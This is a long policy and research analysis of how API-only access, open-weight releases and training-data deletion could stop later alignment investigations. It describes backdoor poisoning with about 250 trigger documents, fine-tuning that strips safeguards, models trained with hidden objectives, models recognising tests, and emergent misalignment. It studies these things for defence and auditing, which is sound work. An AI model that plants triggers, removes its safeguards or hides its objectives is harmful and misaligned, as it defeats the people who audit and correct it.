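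OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. It therefore had no customers, and a rule about what API customers can see would not have helped in this incident.

### What central control makes possible

Keeping the weights in one place has large safety benefits because the developer can monitor, update or withdraw the model for every user at once.

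Governments can also use the control that API-only access gives developers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The models returned on 1 July, nineteen days later. Pressure on a single company was enough to make them unavailable, but it would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

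API-only access makes it harder for outsiders to explain a model's behaviour but easier for the developer, or a government, to correct it. The aims of explaining and correcting behaviour can conflict in the same incident. When OpenAI deactivated its prototype, it removed a dangerous model but also prevented investigators from experimenting on it.

### Whether this is lock-in

API-only access meets the first two conditions for lock-out, at least for outsiders. Some audits depend on access to activations, fine-tuning or raw reasoning, which the usual API doesn't provide. Some developers do offer fine-tuning through an API, so API-only access doesn't have to rule out all three.

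The claim fails because deeper access would not be hard to restore. A developer could show auditors its models' activations without handing over the weights, making customers change their software, or getting competitors to agree. Casper and colleagues propose an API through which auditors run their own tools on the developer's servers, or secure rooms on the developer's premises, with confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign. They compare on-site access to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

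Access stays narrow mostly because developers don't want to widen it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as dependent on the developer's discretion, and access to model internals and training data as "highly limited". Their incentives resemble those of the 1,000 companies that wouldn't adopt a safer protocol, since the developer bears the expense and the risk of leaks while much of the benefit goes to the public. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so a regulator could change their behaviour far more easily than it could change thousands of MCP servers.

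If a developer deletes a retired model, nobody can test it again. If it updates a model without recording which version answered which request, nobody can recover that information under a later agreement. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, how to reliably prove which version was running is an open problem. A signed version label on each response would help a lot, and developers could start adding one now.

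Even if activations were not saved, someone who has the complete text and the same weights can get nearly the same ones by running the text through the model again. Storing them all is impractical. A model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers between layers, at two bytes each, produces 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. For a transcript of five million tokens, they would fill more than six terabytes, while the text alone would take about 20 megabytes. OpenAI says it encrypted its prototype, not that it deleted it, so it may still be able to recompute activations for the Hugging Face transcripts, except for the parts that went missing.

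### What could make access harder to widen

Courts have already faced trade secrecy as an obstacle. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, explains that the court could not verify the secret method but allowed judges to keep using the program. It required written warnings and said the score must not decide a sentence. After enough decisions like this one, secrecy starts to look normal.

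Rost argues that disclosure would largely solve the problem with COMPAS, a simple statistical model, but not with the most advanced AI models, because they can detect tests and change their behaviour. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from access. But Anthropic found its evidence that models can recognise tests without saying so by examining activations, which is a reason to want deeper access.

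Contracts matter most to companies that build on someone else's model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the record of tool calls. Only the developer can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour, and a regulator may have only the inputs and outputs. There is no standard way to get the developer's evidence. If thousands of firms sign contracts that don't cover access to it, each may have to negotiate after an incident, when the developer has most to lose by cooperating.

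Serving software could become an obstacle too. It runs fastest if it discards activations as soon as the next layer has used them. To read activations, engineers need a hook, a point in the code where another program can copy them. Adding a hook to a system that splits a model across many chips could slow the system or require a redesign, and it would get harder if developers spent ten years optimising the software without hooks. But a developer could still run a second, slower copy of the model for auditors. Security is probably the harder problem. Casper and colleagues note that some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and that designing a flexible and safe API is still an open problem.

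### What the law gives evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access in technical terms, but says it may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues think best practice currently corresponds to outputs and minimal information, and that full access to activations falls under "more innovative". If regulators adopt that reading, a developer could comply while showing evaluators little more than a customer sees. A voluntary habit would then become an official standard, and developers would have less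 reason to build better access.

American state laws require less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to submit confidential summaries of risks, but not the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. Both laws cover models used only inside a company, but neither defines key terms such as "extensively". A proposed federal law would let regulators request code, data and weights, but its penalties would apply only to systems released outside the company, so they would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

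A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, although Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still withholding the framework's details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the government's testers see anything beyond outputs.

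## Releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives outsiders almost everything an API withholds, though not the training records. It also gives up the power to change or withdraw the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model at any time but can't close a model that people have already downloaded. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

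The norm of releasing weights is easier to reverse than a release itself. Meta can't recover the copies of its Llama models, but it can keep its next model private. It is therefore much easier to show that one release has put one model beyond correction than to show that the norm will put later models beyond correction.

### What the developer loses and outsiders gain

Suppose a company releases the weights of a coding model, then discovers that the model adds a security hole whenever it works on a certain bank's software. The company can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Some users will never hear about the fix, and others will have built modified versions that the fix doesn't work with. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications share one base model, they may all fail in the same way.

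The developer also can't see how people use their copies, so it can't spot abuse or keep central logs for investigators. A company that serves its model through an API can add a hidden watermark to everything the model writes, but someone running their own copy can leave the watermark out.

Some of this control passes to the companies that host open models, because the largest models need more hardware than most people have. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Even at four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). If the big hosts replaced a faulty model, they would protect many of its users within days.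 This wouldn't help with people who run the model privately, who probably include most of those who want to hide what they do with it. Smaller open models can run on a personal device without a host.

Once weights are released, outsiders have white-box access without needing permission, so they can check the developer's claims themselves. They can't repeat the training without the data and code. Because a release can't be undone, a researcher in 2035 will still be able to test a model released in 2025, whereas METR's investigators couldn't rerun OpenAI's deactivated prototype.

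Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how likely a model is to escape human control, but open release clearly makes the model harder to correct afterwards.

### How the norm has changed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week. Meta let anyone download Llama 2 that July, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. In August 2025 OpenAI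 released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026, and lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. American companies still release open-weight models, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

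People often call these models "open source", but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Tse and colleagues note that such restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A licence gives the developer at most grounds to sue, and it doesn't retrieve any copies of the model.

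Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, so there is no steady trend. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

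Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. These figures all exclude models that companies keep private, so the real gap may be larger.

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments and companies may have only three to seven months to prepare before an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, has it too.

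Governments can still change what developers release next. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source exports, and excludes technology that is already public. DeepSeek and MiniMax have since completed a registration process for releasing models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower American measures, such as bans on government purchases of Chinese models.

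Developers can also change the norm themselves. In August 2026 Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages seven years earlier, but by publishing progressively larger versions of the model rather than by widening access to a single one.

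### Safeguards that survive release

A developer that can't correct a model after release has to build in safeguards that will last. This is hard because anyone running the model can leave out external filters, and further training can undo its trained refusals, sometimes by accident. Safeguards that take a lot of work to remove are called tamper-resistant.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model by filtering its training data in two stages. The first stage searched for terms such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier was then used to select which of the flagged documents to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1%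 of the computing power used for training.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Some questions were too easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so the researchers also used harder versions of the test. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

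The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards had been added after the main training. They also kept their safeguards when the researchers trained them further on unrelated text, as a company might, while the best rival method quickly failed. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

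*Deep Ignorance* has several limits. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. The experiment tested whether the models knew certain facts, not whether they could help someone build a weapon. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a person or a search tool gives it. Also, 10,000 steps is not much training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, but they did not test this.

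The biggest limit for alignment is that filtering seems to remove knowledge better than tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering is unlikely to remove a tendency to deceive. The developer also has to know what to filter before training starts, so it can't repair a fault found after release.

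Work published in 2026 has not produced a clearly better safeguard. One alternative, unlearning, trains a finished model to forget something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. Tse and colleagues describe a newer idea, in which developers put selected abilities into separate parts of a model during training and withhold those parts at release. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

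Open models are also poorly tested for tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that evaluators often test only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. *Open Technical Problems* found only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a pre-release test of how dangerous hostile training could make it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so these tests matter more as open models grow.

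### How much risk one more release adds

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. If three open models can already write convincing scam emails, a fourth adds little risk. This is a sensible way to judge misuse, and it keeps people from blaming open models for harms that were already easy to cause.

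One reply is that small increases add up. Suppose each release raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% over its previous level. Fourteen releases would nearly double the risk, though none would look alarming on its own. To notice this, a regulator would have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest competitor.

An open model can be more dangerous than a closed model that is equally good at finding software flaws, because the company behind the closed one can watch for abuse and suspend accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for open models. They add that evaluators should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after modifying it.

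Marginal risk is less useful for assessing faults specific to one model. A hidden flaw in a new open model can do harm even if twenty similar models don't have it. The benefit of being able to recall the new model depends on how many people use it and how bad its faults are, even when it has no new capabilities.

The same reasoning creates a problem for data filtering. A developer might spend heavily on removing dangerous biological knowledge from its model, and a competitor could then release an equally capable model that still has it. Filtering would reduce the total risk much more if every leading developer did it. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so disputes about marginal risk often rest on guesses.

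### Controlling the chips instead

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models may push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private computers, where nobody can oversee them. Many countries also depend on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Gomes would keep the weights open and govern the chips through attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record that others can use to check what it has done.

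The proposal starts with three rules. Chips would log every training run above a certain size. The most capable models could run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copies from running. Chips would also have to check in with an authority periodically or lose some of their capacity.

Most existing chips can't do this and will keep running for years. Gomes responds that if all new AI chips support attestation and follow the rules, ungoverned chips will become a shrinking share of the total. If the computing power sold doubled every year and old chips never wore out, the ungoverned share would fall to 50% after one year and 12.5% after three.

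If a tenth of new computing power escaped the rules, through smuggling or because some manufacturers refused to take part, the ungoverned share would still fall to about 13% after five years, though never below 10%. But the amount of ungoverned computing power would roughly quadruple in that time. The amount matters because running a harmful model takes a certain amount of computing power, regardless of the world's total.

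That amount is also falling. Gomes cites estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, the same money would buy 81 times as much use after two years. Part of the saving comes from newer chips, but more efficient models also make old chips more useful. Smuggling is also a problem. American authorities broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

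A rule that logs only large training runs would miss changes that remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. Gomes criticises European law for the same gap, because it covers only large modifications to a model.

The second rule has a different problem, which is that published weights will run on any suitable chip. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, but Tse and colleagues say nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. A model that runs only where an authority allows it would also be much less open than what people normally call "open", and encryption would not help with models already released.

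Attestation could still help with activities that need many chips, such as training a leading model or running a million agents at once, but it would not let a developer recall a model after releasing its weights. Gomes admits that governments could abuse the controls to shut down legitimate computing, and proposes requiring several parties to approve any restriction.

### Whether release causes lock-out

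A single release and the norm of releasing do very differently on the four conditions.

| Condition | One released model | The norm of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Recall needs control over every copy | The same is true of each future model |
| Removal | Yes, once other people hold copies | Only for models that developers go on to release |
| Costly restoration | Nobody can find and delete every copy | Developers can keep the next model private, but must all do so |
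| No substitute | Hosts can withdraw a model, but private copies remain | Longer testing before release could catch some faults |

A single release therefore meets all four conditions when the measure is recall, or any correction that has to reach every user. It comes closer to lock-out than anything in MCP or API-only access, because developers, hosts and governments could not find every private copy even if they all agreed. The case is weaker for monitoring, since hosts can do some of it. For interpretability, release does not meet the second condition, because it gives researchers the access they need.

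The norm does not currently meet the condition on costly restoration, because relatively few companies can train a leading model and China's draft rules show that a government can consider changing what they release. But a dangerous ability stays out of open models only if every developer capable of producing it holds back.

The norm of releasing weights could become harder to change as more people rely on it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and another four combined this with training from scratch. If releases stopped, these governments could keep using their copies but would miss out on better models. Companies also have an interest in continued releases, and an industry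 letter published by Microsoft (2026) calls open-weight models an important part of the foundation for American leadership in AI.

Much of the valuable knowledge gained from open models doesn't require public release of the newest ones. Researchers can study many questions on older open models, and developers could give them private access to new ones. Tse and colleagues say that such arrangements preserve many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. But as long as access to closed models depends on the developer's goodwill, researchers have good reason to value weights that nobody can take away. Reliable access to closed models would weaken one of the best arguments for releasing the most capable models openly.

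For models well behind the leaders, the knowledge gained from release is probably worth losing the ability to recall them, because people have had time to learn what similar models can do. The trade-off is worse for models close to the leaders, but delaying release would improve it. Suppose users discover half of a model's remaining serious faults in every six months of use. If the developer served the model through an API for three months before publishing the weights, about 70% of those faults would still be undiscovered at release. If it waited a year, 25% would be undiscovered, and it could have fixed the others while it still controlled every copy.

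## Training data licences and records

Released weights don't show what a developer trained its model on, and nobody can reconstruct the complete text from them. Once the text is gone, no later agreement can restore it. Licences, court settlements and privacy law give developers reasons to delete data, most of them unrelated to alignment.

### Why an investigator might want old data

Suppose that in 2030 a popular coding model turns out to hide failed tests from its users. An investigator with access to the training data could look for documents that taught the model to do this, and for text that an attacker had planted. The developer could remove the suspect documents and retrain the model. It could also rerun part of the training without those documents, changing nothing else, to test whether they were the cause.

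A 2025 Anthropic exercise gives some evidence that training data helps auditors. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had only API access, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show how much the data contributed. But in Anthropic's later test on Claude Haiku 3.5, auditors without the training data rarely succeeded with the older interpretability tools.

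Rerunning a model's training requires more than the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed training Pythia, an open model, from a copy saved halfway through, and changed only the data that followed. They could do this because Pythia's makers had published their code, the saved copies and the internal state of the training software. Without a saved copy, an investigator would have to start from random weights, which few people could afford for a leading model.

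### How influence functions work

Training-data attribution means working out which training examples caused a behaviour. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain and see what changes, but nobody can repeat that for each of a billion documents. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the change without retraining.

The method relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change if each weight moved slightly. For a training example *z* and a query *q*, such as a bad answer the model gave, the estimate is:

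change in the loss on *q* after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇L(*q*)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇L(*q*) and ∇L(*z*) are the two gradients, and H is a matrix describing how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. If the result is positive, training without *z* would have made the model less likely to give the bad answer.

Suppose a model has a single weight, trained to be as close as possible to 2, 4 and 9, with half the squared error as its loss. Training sets the weight to their average, 5. The gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. The last two terms, divided by *n*, give the change in the weight, so the formula predicts that removing 9 would lower the weight by 4/3, to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate is in the right direction but too small, because removing one example in three is a large change.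 With 1,000 examples, the error would be about 0.1% of the change. More data doesn't eliminate the errors for real networks, because they violate the formula's assumptions in other ways.

An investigator can compute ∇L(*q*), the gradient of the loss on the bad answer *q*, from the weights and the answer, but computing ∇L(*z*) for a training document *z* requires the document's text. The curvature matrix H also depends on the training data, although a sample of similar data may be good enough to estimate it. Computing a gradient for every document takes roughly as much computation as training on all of them once, so researchers use approximations or score only a shortlist of documents.

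In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure. They train the model slightly towards and away from an output it produced, then measure how its loss on the training samples changes. This avoids some of the difficult mathematics but still requires the training samples.

### How well attribution works

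The latest research gives reasons to doubt influence scores. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the top-scoring documents had the property that mattered. For example, if the query were a dangerous answer laid out as a recipe, cookery pages might score highly because of their format. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing examples or giving them more weight. Berdoz and colleagues call the whole task a fundamental open problem.

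*Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability to make data attribution faster and more accurate. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation, which is also what an alignment investigator would want from it.

Investigators need something better than a text search to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, because the data that caused the behaviour may not resemble it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including that AI should enslave humans. Searching the fine-tuning data for "enslave" would not have found the cause.

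A developer that deletes its training data today loses less than it would in theory, because current tools might point to the wrong documents anyway. But a better tool in 2032 would be useless for a model whose data had been deleted.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

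Adding 250 of these documents poisoned models of every size, but 100 were not enough. The largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter models' training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

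At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set would have contained about 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. With the full text and knowledge of the trigger, the auditor could find them all in a single search. A developer that wants to be able to investigate poisoning should therefore keep a complete, searchable copy of the training data, because a sample or a list of websites would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents.

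The study doesn't test record-keeping. Souly and colleagues note that defenders have the advantage of being able to inspect their data after the attacker has acted, but this is true only if they still have the data. Even then, an investigator may not know what trigger to search for. Searching for the response may not work either, because Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a chosen response without that response ever appearing in the training data. The study also doesn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that developers use to make models safe, though further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

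### Licences that expire

Developers increasingly pay for data, usually under private contracts. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 share prospectus licensing deals totalling $203 million, with terms of two to three years. That year, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to an AI company. A model can easily outlast such a licence. If the contract also requires the developer to delete its copies when the licence ends, people could still be using the model after its training data is gone. Outsiders can't tell how common that requirement is, because they can't read most of the contracts.

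A licence to train a model on text doesn't necessarily allow the developer to show that text to an outside auditor or put it in a search tool. Even with a complete archive, the developer could still need permission from hundreds of publishers before an investigator could use it.

Developers sometimes delete training data even when no contract requires it. Business Insider reported in 2024 that OpenAI had deleted two large collections of books used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's lawyers said the company deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. Regulators can also order deletion, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

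### What Anthropic had to destroy

The best-documented deletion terms come from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites. In 2025 the judge found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them, according to AP (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. Anthropic has thirty days from final judgment to do this and must certify it in writing. It may keep books it scanned itself, along with copies of those scans. It must also keep anything covered by another court order or legal duty to preserve, so a second lawsuit could delay the destruction.

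The settlement does not require Anthropic to change its models. One author asked the court to order Anthropic to delete them, and another wanted Claude to name its sources. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected both requests in July as beyond the scope of the settlement.

Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, destroying the files does little harm to investigations, because the files would not help explain how any commercial Claude model behaves. They might still help explain the behavior of an unreleased research model. It would be more worrying if other companies copied the destruction clause into settlements over data that they did use in released models.

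The settlement also produced a good record of part of the collection. To divide the money, the parties listed 482,460 works with their titles, authors, publishers and registration numbers. Copyright owners can search this list, but the administrator does not publish it. The list includes only books that met the settlement's conditions, far fewer than the millions Anthropic downloaded.

### Court rulings since the settlement

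In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled on 29 September that ROSS infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a competing research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The decision may not apply to general chatbots, because the court stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the material for a very similar purpose. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the law wrong. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, an industry association that defends training as fair use, treats the combined lawsuits against OpenAI as the next major test.

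These rulings give developers that expect to win in court a reason to keep good records, and those that expect to lose a reason to delete them. If the legality of training depends on where a developer got each book, the developer needs records to prove that it bought them, but an author could use the same records to prove that it didn't. A developer that expects to lose has a reason to delete what it can before a lawsuit becomes likely, because the duty to preserve evidence normally begins at that point.

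### What the European summary leaves out

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, in which developers list the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, and state whether they used licensed material, customer data or AI-generated text.

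Answers in the Commission's training summary template can be very broad. One box for the amount of text covers everything from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Large developers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they took from each, so the list could easily omit an obscure site with 250 poisoned pages. They also state whether they have commercial licences and for what types of content, but need not name the publishers. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, according to *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide from the compliance company ISMS.online.

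A newspaper could use the summary to find out whether a developer had copied much of its website. The summary would be of little use to an alignment investigator, because it contains none of the training text and doesn't give the order in which the developer trained the model on it. A website's name also reveals little about that text if the site has changed since the developer copied it.

The European Commission describes its template for training data summaries as a minimum for public information, and it doesn't stop developers from keeping complete records privately. The template would cause a problem only if companies came to treat the summary as the only record they needed, and there is no good evidence yet that they will.

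### Models with public training data

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data for its OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) describes an early version with three trillion tokens. The institute trained a model of about a billion parameters on data from this version, and it performed comparably to other models of that size.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that connects OLMo's answers to its training text. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, then retrieves the documents containing them and ranks those documents by relevance. To find passages quickly, it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary. Each search step halves the remaining possibilities, so finding a phrase among three trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

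Exact matching misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It worked well on passages of seven tokens but did much worse than another method on passages longer than fifteen, because each renamed variable broke up the match. A match also doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, since the model might have written the same common phrase without it.

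OLMo shows that a capable developer can publish its training data, but not that a company could do the same with licensed books or private conversations. Researchers can use OLMo to test attribution methods and learn how training data affects models in general, but they can't use it to find which document caused a fault in Claude or Gemini.

### Text written by AI

Before late 2022, people wrote nearly all the prose online. Web pages now mix human and AI writing, usually without labels, and nobody can fully undo this because detectors make too many mistakes to separate the two reliably. A developer that collects fresh web text in 2026 will therefore train its model partly on the output of earlier models.

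A behaviour is harder to trace when the training data includes text written by other models. An investigator might trace it to a web page, find that another company's model wrote the page, and then need that company's training data as well. The behaviour may not even be visible in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so it is probably a bigger risk when a company trains on its own models' output than when it collects text from the web.

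Dated archives solve part of the problem. The Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996, and the nonprofit Common Crawl since 2008. A page saved in 2020 can't contain anything from ChatGPT. Researchers could train one model on old pages and another on recent ones, then compare the models to see whether AI-written text had introduced an unwanted habit. The comparison would be imperfect because the subjects people write about have changed too.

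The archives can't supply human writing about anything that happened after 2022, and they miss many private and paywalled pages. They also face the same pressures as developers, since publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their pages. An archive can't show which of its pages a given company used, or how it filtered them.

### Good reasons to delete

Training data contains people's names, medical problems and private messages, so a permanent archive would be a target for thieves. Someone who asks a company to erase their data has a fair complaint if the company keeps a copy for hypothetical research, and authors have an equally good case against a company that keeps pirated copies of their books. The possibility that alignment researchers will want the data later doesn't automatically outweigh these rights.

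Storage cost is a much weaker excuse for not keeping training data. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which would fit on three large hard drives. A search index might double or triple that, but storage would still cost very little compared with training the model.

Licensing can also improve records, because a developer that pays per book has to count the books. The *Bartz* parties had a strong reason to make their list of works accurate, since each work was worth about $3,000. A developer that pays a flat fee for a whole archive has much less reason to count. Even a perfect payment ledger might record only that the developer bought a book, not which models it trained on it.

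A company that deletes its training text could keep a hash of each document, so that an investigator who later found the same document could confirm that it had been in the training data. The hash would reveal nothing else, and it would not match a copy that differed by even one character. For sensitive material, it might be better to leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian, who would open it only for a serious investigation. Licences would have to allow this, and such a clause is much easier to add before signing than after the copies are gone.

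For a published book, a record of the title and edition may be enough, because an investigator can buy another copy. Losing material that exists nowhere else, such as examples written by contractors or web pages that nobody archived, is much worse. If a developer deletes such material without keeping a substitute, tracing a fault to it meets all four conditions for lock-out. Correcting the fault may not meet them, because the developer can often retrain the model without knowing the fault's source.

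There seems to be no documented case of an alignment investigation that failed because someone had deleted training data. The poisoning study shows that a few documents can plant a behaviour in a model, and Anthropic's exercise suggests that training data helps auditors find a behaviour. The claim that deletion will one day prevent people from correcting a dangerous model is an inference from these results.

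The inference is weakest for faults that don't come from documents. Developers also train models by setting them tasks and rewarding success, and a habit such as cheating on tests may well start there. An investigator would then need the tasks, the scoring programs and the model's attempts, which the developer usually produces itself and can keep without a publisher's permission.

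## Reasoning that is not written in words

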